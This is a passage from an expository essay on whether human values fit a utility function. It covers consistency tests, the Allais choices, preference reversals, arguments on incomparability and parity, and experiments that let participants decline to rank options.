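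Anyone who always refuses to kill civilians passes automatically, which accounts for part of this result. But most participants chose a compromise at least once, and 59 per cent of those who did so in this version of the war also had no violations. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an unconscious system that weighs conflicting moral values and picks the solution that seems most right. They argue against the psychologist Joshua Greene's proposal that an emotional prohibition on harming people can't be weighed against a calculation of lives saved. Greene replied that his theory does allow for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that it can't explain compromises that are also consistent.

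This is better evidence about values than any experiment with money, and it favours the utility function. However, the function that fits changes with the story. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the average answers, with weights on civilians and soldiers that add up to 1. The weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither side had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. When the story changed, 78 per cent of participants gave different answers. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind builds a temporary function for each situation.

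People can consistently change their answer because the soldiers volunteered, since consent is a good reason to do so. But then a function of the numbers of deaths alone doesn't represent what these people value. A function that did would have to include consent, and probably guilt, age, promises and much else. The experiment shows that many people can trade off two values consistently while everything else stays fixed. It provides little evidence about whether their judgements across different situations fit a single function.

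### What else could pass

Someone could also pass these tests without meeting all the conditions for a utility function. For example, a participant might give civilians absolute priority and consider soldiers only to break ties. Debreu showed that no utility function can represent this lexicographic ordering when the options vary continuously. The participant would still pass, because they would always spare every civilian, and a function that puts nearly all its weight on civilians would fit those answers. Afriat's theorem shows that any finite set of choices satisfying GARP fits a continuous utility function, so passing is no evidence that a person's values are continuous.

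Consistency in these experiments is also weak evidence of completeness, because most of them force a choice. A person who has no idea how to compare two accounts can split the points equally every time and get a consistency score of 1. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may look consistent because they follow a simple rule, in which case their choices may not reveal their real preferences.

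Ordinary shopping is an even easier test to pass. If a family's income rises enough each year that it could not have afforded that year's purchases in any earlier year, its purchases cannot violate GARP. Experimenters avoid this by using budgets that cross, as the shopper's do. Their tests are good at detecting people who choose at random, but much worse at detecting people who follow a rule they don't care about.

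### The Allais choices

GARP tests whether any utility function fits. Expected utility is more demanding, and Allais's choices put it to the test. In a version with dollars, people first choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

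Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing, and then choose D, because 10 per cent is almost as good as 11 per cent and the prize is much larger. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three outcomes. Preferring A to B requires

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

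0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This is the opposite of what the first choice required, so no utilities fit both choices. The two choices differ only in the outcome of an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which is $1 million in A and B and nothing in C and D, so preferring A and D violates independence. These preferences don't violate transitivity, and an ordinal utility function that ranks A above B and D above C fits them.

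Most experiments use a simpler version, called the common ratio effect. People choose between a certain $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $40. They then choose again with both chances divided by four, between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. Dividing by four can't change which option has the higher expected utility, but many people first take the certain $30 and then the 20 per cent chance of $40.

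Random error can produce this pattern even in someone who follows expected utility. Suppose a person slightly prefers the $30 in both cases. They pick it 80 per cent of the time when it is certain. The gambles in the second pair are worth less and closer together in value, so a lapse of attention is more likely to change the choice, and they pick the $30 gamble 55 per cent of the time. They will then show the common ratio effect in 0.80 × 0.45 = 36 per cent of trials and the opposite pattern in 0.20 × 0.55 = 11 per cent.

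McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking people to state values for the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that noise distorts stated values too. They prefer a stricter test of choices, under which an experiment shows the effect only if more than half of the choices in the first pair favour the certain prize and more than half in the second favour the riskier gamble. Under the usual models of noise, random error can shrink a majority but can't reverse it.

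The common ratio effect appeared in 78 per cent of 143 earlier studies by the ordinary standard. Echenique and Tserenjigmid, using the stricter test, find it in 41 per cent of them and the reverse effect in 7 per cent. In the data that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, each effect appears in 10 per cent of cases. They attribute much of the difference to the choice of gambles, because earlier researchers mostly tested a narrow range where the effect is strong. Noise therefore accounts for much of the evidence against expected utility, but people still depart from it in a predictable direction within that narrow range.

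### Choosing and pricing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices can conflict with the prices they set. Participants chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but asked for more money to give up the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $8 and the riskier bet at $12, but chooses the safer bet over the riskier one. Taken at face value, their preferences form a cycle, because they prefer the riskier bet to $10, $10 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one.

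Some psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences here and construct them when asked. Some economists thought that people do have stable preferences, and that one of the methods measures them badly. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that both methods are noisy to different degrees. Someone who really prefers the safer bet might choose it 80 per cent of the time but, because setting prices is harder, give it the higher price only 60 per cent of the time. They would then choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher in 32 per cent of trials, and choose the riskier bet but price the safer one higher in 12 per cent.

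O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In roughly 70 to 80 per cent of them, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when pricing. Yet in 80 to 90 per cent, stable preferences with some noise could explain the results. This test is lenient, because it uses only the overall proportions of people who favoured each bet. The newer experiments had recorded choices and prices from the same people. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used this information, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data.

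The stronger test also assumes that tastes and errors follow a bell curve, so some of the rejections may be due to that assumption. If the rejections are genuine, a researcher couldn't recover someone's "true" attitude to risk simply by adjusting all their prices in one direction, because choosing made people more cautious in about half of the groups and pricing did in the other half.

### The 600 lives

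Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example of framing, published in 1981, concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

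Noise is a poor explanation of this result. If preferences were fixed, the share choosing the certain option could fall from 72 to 22 per cent only if people who preferred that option chose it almost every time when they read about lives saved, but chose almost at random when they read about deaths. People who preferred the gamble would have to choose almost at random when they read about lives saved, and take the gamble almost every time when they read about deaths.

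More plausibly, some participants understood the options differently. They may have read "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and that doctors could still help some of the others. If so, they were not comparing the same outcomes, and their answers don't conflict. But for anyone who took the two descriptions to mean the same thing, no single utility function over numbers of survivors implies both answers.

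Both experiments changed the wording of a dilemma, but Guzmán and colleagues also changed a morally relevant fact, whereas Tversky and Kahneman changed only the description. This is why many people who would defend adjusting their judgement because soldiers had volunteered would be embarrassed to have adjusted it because of the word "saved".

### Circles of preference

In 1969 Tversky had also tried to produce intransitive choices. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5 to $4. The chances in neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart, so he expected people to pick the larger prize. The difference in chances was obvious between the first gamble and the last, so he expected people to pick the better chance there. Several of the eight students he tested tended to choose intransitively, but he had selected these eight because they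 seemed likely to.

Tversky had each student choose between the same gambles many times, and looked at which gamble the student picked more often. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that these majorities can form a circle even if the person's preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose someone has three moods, each a third of the time. In the first they rank A above B above C, in the second B above C above A, and in the third C above A above B. They will pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, they found that changing but transitive preferences could explain many of the results.

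The same thing happens when researchers pool the choices of different people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose between pairs of snacks. Their combined choices between fruit snacks, M&M's and KitKats form a circle, but this could happen if people had different transitive rankings and each person picked the snack they preferred 87 per cent of the time.

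Changing preferences can't explain every circle, and Starmer found strong evidence of the kind of circle that Quiggin had thought undesirable. Where changing preferences do explain the data, the person has a different utility function for each mood. This defends transitivity as a description of what people prefer at a given moment, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a single function to represent a person's values, because they would still have to choose one of those functions or decide how to combine them.

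The experiment by Choi and colleagues could not have found circles of this sort because it used only two goods. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that with two goods, anyone who violates GARP also reverses a preference between two particular options, as the shopper did, so transitivity adds nothing to the test. With three goods, a person can choose in a circle without such a reversal.

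*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the two kinds of violation. Each of 154 participants divided tokens between three accounts 50 times. They knew that one account had a one-third chance of paying out, but not how the remaining two-thirds chance was split between the other two. Only 20 participants (13 per cent) fitted a utility function exactly, and none fitted expected utility exactly, assuming they thought the two uncertain accounts equally likely to pay. Most came close to fitting some utility function, though. For the typical participant, shrinking the budgets by 3.6 per cent removed every violation.

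All of the other 134 participants directly reversed at least one preference, and 25 of them also had a circle that contained no direct reversal. Dembo and colleagues interpret the reversals as failures of completeness and the remaining circles as failures of transitivity, so by this interpretation failures of completeness are much more common. In a companion experiment where participants knew the probability of every outcome, they found that departures from independence were small compared with more basic failures, such as reversing a preference or choosing a plainly worse gamble. If this result holds more widely, decades of work on Allais's choices have concentrated on one of the smaller problems for expected utility.

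It is less clear that the reversals show incompleteness. A reversal does show that the participant wasn't always picking the best option according to one complete ranking. But someone with a complete ranking could still reverse a preference by misjudging the position of the mouse or becoming more cautious halfway through. Participants had to choose an allocation in every round, so someone with no preference between two allocations would have left the same kind of record as someone who had a preference and made a mistake.

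## Arguments that some values cannot be ranked against each other

Philosophers describe a hard choice and think carefully about whether either option is better, rather than making people choose. Many conclude that some options cannot be ranked against each other. If a person's preferences follow that judgement, no utility function represents those preferences.

### No common unit, or no ranking

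The followers of Pythagoras discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable, meaning that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. But the diagonal is still longer than the side.

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang recommends a similar usage for values. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and two options are incomparable if no ranking holds between them. The terms are easy to confuse because many philosophers use "incommensurable" more strictly, for two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

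One argument against a common unit of value is that it would distort how we care about things. If the same unit measured the value of a child and a beach holiday, losing the child would be like losing some large number of holidays. Even if this is right, no parent has trouble ranking the two, and an ordinal utility function only has to give the child a higher number. A cardinal function doesn't need a common unit of value either, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's method builds its scale from preferences between gambles. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that models such as expected utility theory are therefore inaccurate at best as representations of value. This is a fair criticism of reading utilities as amounts of value, but it doesn't affect the as-if reading.

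Incomparability rules out even an ordinal utility function. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that if neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good, we can't give each a number that marks its place in the ranking.

People often cite Isaiah Berlin's pluralism in support of incomparability. He argued that fundamental values such as justice and mercy cannot all be fully realised together, so a political ideology built around one of them will sacrifice others. A judge who pardons a thief out of mercy gives up some justice. But one option can be better even when either choice involves a loss. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate may take two scoops of vanilla and still miss the chocolate. Very different things can also be easy to compare, as when we judge Mozart more creative than a hopeless sculptor. Berlin's pluralism helps explain how two options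 could be incomparable, but we need particular cases to show that any are.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. His argument applies the small-improvement test to how good the careers are. With an extra $1,000 of pay as the improvement, it runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
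2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By 2 and 3, they are not equally good.
5. So the legal career is neither better than the musical one, nor worse, nor equally good.

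"Better" has to mean "better as a career" in every line. If it meant "better paid" in line 2 and "more fulfilling" in line 3, the careers could still be equally good. When the meaning stays the same, the reasoning is hard to fault, so critics usually dispute lines 1 and 3.

When someone can't rank two careers, people who think all values can be ranked may say that one career is better and the person doesn't know which, since nobody can foresee how twenty years as a clarinettist would go. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) answers with a case that leaves little to find out. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how the drinks taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

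A sceptic could accept this about drinks but deny that it applies to important choices, so *Hard Choices* adds a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, and judges that neither would hurt more overall. Chang also describes a hiring committee that studies everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She regards this as positive evidence that neither is better. The committee is a weaker example because its members could just as sincerely reach the same conclusion if they had overlooked a small difference.

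The appeal to ignorance is more convincing about which career is better for someone than about which one they prefer. A career can easily be better for a person without their knowing it. It is harder to believe that they already prefer law if long reflection reveals no such preference. People do misjudge their preferences, but anyone who claims that a person has a hidden preference needs evidence of it.

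Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. The legal career is better than the musical career at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one. If the two were equally good when law paid exactly $90,000, law would be better at $90,000.50 and worse at $89,999.50, so one dollar would turn a worse career into a better one. Chang finds this unbelievable for careers that differ so much, and concludes that at some salaries law is neither better nor worse than music, nor equally good.

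### Is "better" just vague?

This reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet if we keep removing grains we end up without one. A common explanation is that "heap" is vague, so in borderline cases it is unclear whether the word applies.

Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, he compares it with "redder". An orange-red and a purple-red may not seem equally red, even though neither seems redder. On his view, at middling salaries it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. Line 1 of the argument is the statement that it is false, so Broome can reject that line without claiming to know which career is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, similarly objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this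 kind of indeterminacy.

Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. Suppose that over some range of salaries, law is definitely not better than music and music is definitely not better than law. The top of that range is presumably blurred, so just above it music is definitely not better, but it is unsettled whether law is. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that law is then better, because nothing supports the opposite claim. But if law is better there, the range has a sharp upper edge, which is hard to believe. Broome concluded that no such range exists.

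Critics have produced many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) finds it too dubious to support Broome's conclusion. *Incommensurability as vagueness* defends the vagueness view without using the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases.

Chang replies that hard choices can't be settled by redefining words. If we disagree over whether a man with thinning hair is bald, we can agree on a definition and move on. But someone torn between two careers would learn nothing about which to pursue from a new definition of "better".

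Even if Broome is right, using a single utility function is still a problem, because the modeller makes precise something that the person left vague. For each way of making "better" precise, one career is better or they are equally good, but different ways give different rankings. We could say that law is definitely better only when it is better on all of them, which is how a multi-utility representation works.

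### Choosing without comparing

The person with two careers on offer will probably end up in one of them, but this doesn't show that they compared the two and preferred the one they chose. Savage himself warned that when someone regards two options as equivalent, their choice between them "should not be regarded as significant". The same is true if they have a preferential gap.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a justified choice. The stricter one requires an option that is at least as good as every alternative, while the weaker one requires only that no alternative is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that when two options are incomparable, neither meets the stricter standard, but either can meet the weaker one. If the weaker standard is enough, people can choose reasonably without ranking their options.

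Raz thinks that a want can settle a choice between incomparable options without making the chosen option better. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, and you want the pear. Raz says your want makes it rational to take the pear but is no reason to rate it more highly. Chang suspects that this counts the want twice. If what you want affects which dessert is better, it should have been included in the original comparison, and the pear was already better. If it doesn't, then choosing on that basis replaces the question of which dessert is better with a different one.

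Chang doubts that anyone can choose rationally between incomparable options. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student torn between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. If the student's options were incomparable, Chang thinks, he could only have "plumped" for one, without reasons to guide him. But people reason about which career to choose, so she infers that the careers must be comparable.

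### Parity

Chang proposes that such careers are "on a par". They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, since he is clearly more creative. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. There must then be a fourth way for the two to compare, besides one being more creative, less creative or equally creative.

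This argument also looks like the heap puzzle. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Chang had anticipated the objection and replied that comparability, unlike baldness, doesn't seem to come in degrees, though she conceded that her reply might not be decisive.

If parity exists, it rules out a utility function just as incomparability does. *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves that giving each option a range of numbers can't represent parity either. A multi-utility representation would leave the two careers unranked but not show whether they were on a par or incomparable.

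The distinction matters more for what the person should do. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and thereby create a new reason to stick with it. Suppose someone commits to music, and an economist fits a utility function to their later choices. The function might correctly show that they prefer music, but they had no such preference before committing.

### Refusing to compare

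Raz also argued that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons. Suppose somebody offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because of what accepting would symbolise. In his view, being a companion or a friend involves believing that companionship and money can't be compared. He does not mean that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. Raz thinks such people have merely chosen a life in which they are incapable of that kind of relationship.

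Chang objects that people's attitudes to friendship and money are asymmetric. Someone who would never sell a friendship would gladly pay to have one, if that were possible. Incomparability would not favor either one, so she thinks these attitudes show "emphatic comparability", in which friendship ranks above money, at least up to some very large amount. That seems right about many people, and a utility function can represent it. But Raz's example also raises a problem for measuring values by asking for prices. A person who won't name a price may be expressing what friendship means to them. A researcher who records the refusal as a very high price, or as a failure to understand the question, has replaced that person's view of friendship with another one.

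Elizabeth Anderson argues more broadly that there is no truth about which of two goods is better when comparing their overall worth would serve no practical purpose. On her account, to value something is to have a favourable attitude towards it that makes sense on reflection, and different goods call for different attitudes. She thinks it would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying" to rank every work of art, and that a leisurely Sunday afternoon should leave room for whims. In her most serious case, a person can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks this person would ask what they owe to their mother and their friend, rather than which is worth more.

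Chang replies that people sometimes do need comparisons that Anderson calls pointless, that few choices are like the Sunday afternoon, and that goods can be comparable without sharing a property. For example, a museum with room for one more painting has to compare two candidates. But this example shows only that the curators can form a ranking when they need one. Completeness requires a ranking of every pair, including those that nobody has had any reason to compare. Such gaps may matter little in a model of museum purchases, but they still count against the claim that the curators' present values are complete.

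### Wedgwood on what a preference is

The arguments so far concern whether one option is better than another. Decision theorists could reply that utility functions represent preferences, and that a rational person's preferences might be orderly even if values aren't. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* argues that even ideally rational preferences may have no utility measure.

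One argument against completeness, the requirement that people can compare every pair of options, is that human minds are finite. The standard representation theorems need preferences over infinitely many options, because the options include every gamble we can build from the outcomes. People probably can't have infinitely many preferences, and rationality can't require the impossible. A weaker requirement, that people could fill the gaps in their preferences consistently, avoids this objection, but a person's preferences may then correspond to a set of utility functions instead of one.

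Wedgwood then considers three things that "preference" might mean and argues that none gives utility the role that decision theorists want.

If preferring one thing to another means liking it more, you can have conflicting preferences without being irrational. You might like a man's company for his wit and dislike it for his callousness. You could then like dinner with him more than dinner alone in one way and less in another, so your preferences would not rank the two consistently.

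If preferences are defined by choices, they can depend on what else is available. Suppose someone can't rank a career in the army against one in the church, and treats both as acceptable when offered the two. If they are also offered an army career with $500 more pay, they treat that career and the church as acceptable, but not the original army career. Wedgwood says that the person now prefers the church to the original army career, although they didn't before, so no fixed set of utility functions fits their preferences. A defender of using such sets can avoid this by defining preference using only choices between two options. By that definition, the person never prefers the church to the original army career. They reject the original army career when offered all three because the better-paid version beats it, and a set of utility functions can represent this.

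A preference could also be a judgement that one option is better. But suppose you are 51 per cent confident that A is slightly better than B, and 49 per cent confident that B is enormously better than A. It would be sensible to choose B, even though you think A is probably better. The sensible choice depends on the average of how good each option might be, weighted by how likely you think each possibility is. These averages meet the requirements of expected utility theory, but Wedgwood argues that preferences and utility are then redundant, because beliefs about goodness are enough to determine the choice.

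This is a strong objection to theories that define rational choice by preferences, but it does not affect economists who only want to summarise behaviour. It also does not replace utility with a complete ranking by goodness, since Wedgwood thinks the relevant kind of goodness sometimes ranks options only partially.

### From cases to a person's values

A person's preferences are incomplete if there is even one pair of options they can't rank, so one well-chosen case can reveal more about whether preferences are complete than hundreds of forced choices. But philosophers mostly report their own judgements, which can't show how many people have such gaps or how often they occur.

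Judging that neither option is better is also different from having no preference. According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On this view, someone could agree that neither career is better and still prefer music, much as people have favourite colours without thinking the other colours worse. Their preferences might even be complete, so to find out whether a person has a preferential gap, we have to apply the small-improvement test to that person's own preferences.

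Considered judgements are more directly relevant to whether a gap in someone's ranking is a mistake. If a person understands both careers, has thought calmly about them and still has no preference, they have made no obvious error. A modeller who says the person ought to rank them therefore needs an argument about what rationality requires.

### Refining the options

People who can't rank two options can sometimes look for a better one. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) propose describing the options in more detail before weighing the conflicting values. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. Dividing it seems to leave each with less, until they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

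The same thing can happen within one person. Suppose an editor is deciding whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad. She cares about honesty and kindness but has no idea how to weigh them. She first considers only the top two options in this table, then notices that there are two ways of telling him:

| Option | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him | 8 | 4 |
| Say nothing | 2 | 6 |
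| Tell him in front of his guests | 8 | 1 |
| Tell him privately, with suggestions | 8 | 7 |

Each score for "tell him" is the average of the scores for the two ways of telling him. Telling him privately is at least as good as every other option on both values, so she can choose it whatever weights she gives them.

London and Mohseni prove that refining an option has some chance of revealing an option like this, provided that the person's uncertainty allows for that possibility. That condition comes close to assuming the result, and they acknowledge that refinement may add options without resolving the conflict. The lawyer-clarinettist might find a law firm that would let them play in an orchestra two days a week, but the patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of headaches may find no third treatment.

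Even when refinement works, it doesn't rank the original options. The editor still can't say whether keeping quiet is better than criticising the novel in front of his guests, though she no longer needs to. London and Mohseni recommend that people "refine, then maximize", and treat their current utility function as provisional. If refining turns up no option that is best on every value, the person must either find weights for their values or choose without them.

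## Experiments and surveys that let people decline to rank

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop for an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. If the shop had stocked only one, he would happily have bought it. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) repeat this story in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* because most choice experiments would miss his indecision. Schelling would have to pick an encyclopedia, and the experimenters would record that he preferred it.

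To observe a preferential gap, researchers have to let people decline to choose. Economists also like to pay participants according to their choices, to give them a reason to answer carefully, so they need a rule for what people who decline receive. Some people may then decline because they like what the rule gives them. For example, if a coin flip decides for them, someone who enjoys gambling might decline despite having a clear preference.

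### Leaving the question out

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti tried to avoid this problem by ignoring any question a participant couldn't answer. They asked 639 Americans to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else, while another paid $11 and $9. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, then based the person's payment on the gamble the estimate implied they would pick from a new pair. The estimate left out "I don't know" answers, so guessing could only make it less accurate.

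In this experiment, 39 per cent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but this was the answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Participants who used this answer gave it to only about three questions in 50.

Most of the gaps seem to come from uncertainty about how to weigh a safer payment against a chance of more money, rather than about how often the word of the day is a verb. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37 per cent still said at least once that they didn't know.

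The same 639 people also compared the same gambles without the option to decline. When they had to choose, they went against 14 per cent of the preferences they stated when they could decline. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they weren't aware of. On that interpretation, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences.

This figure is much weaker evidence than the 39 per cent, because a single reversal is enough to count. Someone with complete preferences who slips on one question in twenty has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one reversal over 45 questions. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish gaps in preferences from random choice here. They show that people reversed most often on the pairs that other people most often said they couldn't rank. Gaps would explain this pattern, but so could slips,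 because people make more of them when a comparison is hard.

### Letting a coin decide

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) looked for a pattern of choices that complete preferences couldn't easily explain. They asked 55 people, mostly students at Maastricht University, to choose between two urns of red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour would win them €15. Participants were told the first urn's chance of winning, which fell from 100 per cent to zero in steps of five percentage points, but not the mix of colours in the second urn. For each pair, they could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random device with equal odds picked for them.

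Suppose a participant thinks the second urn gives them a 42 per cent chance. They should choose the first urn when its chance is 45 per cent or more, and the second when the first urn's chance is 40 per cent or less. If their estimate matched one of the steps exactly, they might leave that one choice to the coin. But someone who can say only that the chance is between 33 and 47 per cent might be unable to rank the urns at 35, 40 and 45 per cent.

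Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 people who made plainly worse choices at the ends of the list. Of the remaining 35, 17 (48 per cent) used the coin more than once. To check whether this was due to carelessness or a failure to notice small differences, they replaced the second urn with a guaranteed €7.50 for another group. Only 10 per cent of that group used the coin more than once. They also considered whether treating several different probabilities as the same could explain the repeated coin use. Only 3 of the 17 distorted probabilities enough for this to be the reason.

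A liking for coin tosses is harder to rule out. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Cettolin and Riedl offered the coin for a small fee. Among people who had used it more than once, half were never willing to pay, which fits the theory of incomplete preferences. About a third were always willing to pay and seem to have wanted the coin toss itself. If the first experiment had a similar mix, incomplete preferences would explain the choices of about a quarter of its participants.

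We also learn little about values from these gaps. Everyone wanted the €15, but they lacked a definite belief about the second urn. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), likewise attributes the pattern to people considering several probabilities possible. Someone who does so violates completeness when choosing between gambles, but may have no trouble ranking the prizes.

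### Paying to wait

Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied choices between ordinary goods, with no explicit gambles. Participants at the University of St Andrews chose from menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different features. One group had to choose every time. The other could say "I'm not choosing now" and decide later, for a fee of £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. At the end, the experimenters picked one menu per person, and one participant in four won the headset they had finally chosen from it.

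Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 35 per cent of the 154 people who were allowed to defer choosing did so at least once. The choices people did make were fully consistent for 71 per cent of those who could defer, compared with 57 per cent of the 128 who couldn't. This suggests that some apparent irrationality comes from making people choose between options they can't rank.

People who defer also make fewer choices, which gives them fewer chances to contradict themselves. To adjust for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of simulated random choosers who would have passed the same test, which shrank the difference between the groups from 14 percentage points to about 4. Results from a personality questionnaire better support their interpretation. Among people who had to choose, only 47 per cent of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70 per cent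 of the most decisive third. Among people who could defer, the indecisive were at least as consistent as the decisive.

People can have other reasons to pay for a delay. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have been paying for information. Nobody could try the headsets in the second experiment, and the results were similar. In the first experiment, 58 people also deferred when the menu contained a single headset, although waiting could gain them nothing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis, but the results hold with them included. In another experiment, which used gambles instead of headsets, being able to defer made no overall difference to consistency.

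An earlier experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) came closer to the small-improvement test. People could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or wait a week and then choose between the two. Committing slightly improved whichever option they chose. Someone who prefers one option should therefore commit to it, and someone who is indifferent should commit to either. Many participants waited, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted as a sign of a gap in their preferences. But a person might also wait because they expect their circumstances or mood to change during the week.

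### When people can choose several options

In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) reports a result that favours completeness. He let 214 people choose among four paid tasks: adding numbers, checking spelling, copying text and a memory exercise. They could select several tasks from a menu, and a random draw decided which of those they did. In one version of each menu, they earned a tiny bonus for every task they selected, so anyone indifferent between two tasks had a reason to select both.

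Someone with a gap might also select both, but choices from several menus can distinguish a gap from equal goodness. Suppose a person selects both copying and spelling when these are the only tasks, and prefers adding to copying. If copying and spelling are equally good to them, they must also prefer adding to spelling, and should select only adding when all three are available. If they can't rank spelling against either of the others, they might select adding and spelling but not copying.

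When Bouacida paid the bonus, complete and transitive preferences fitted 40 per cent of participants' sets of choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences fitted no more. A model in which people have complete preferences but become more or less selective depending on the menu fitted 96 per cent. Indifference was widespread, even when participants could practise the tasks before choosing.

This is good evidence that rejecting a model of complete preferences doesn't automatically support a model with gaps. It is weaker evidence that people have no gaps, because participants had to select at least one task, and with only four tasks, many people with a gap might never have seen a menu that revealed it.

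### Gaps, indifference and effort

How many people seem to have gaps in their preferences depends heavily on what happens when they decline to rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti review earlier experiments with very different results. About 10 per cent of people showed indecision when saying "I don't know" meant that the experimenter chose for them. When people could say they were unsure but still had to give a best estimate, 87 per cent did so at least once. An experiment will miss some gaps if declining has a drawback, but without one it will also record passing doubts.

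Nielsen and Rigotti have fairly good evidence that their participants distinguished gaps from indifference. When they asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. People tended to report indifference when two gambles were similar and gaps when they were very different. "I don't know" answers took slightly longer than others, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

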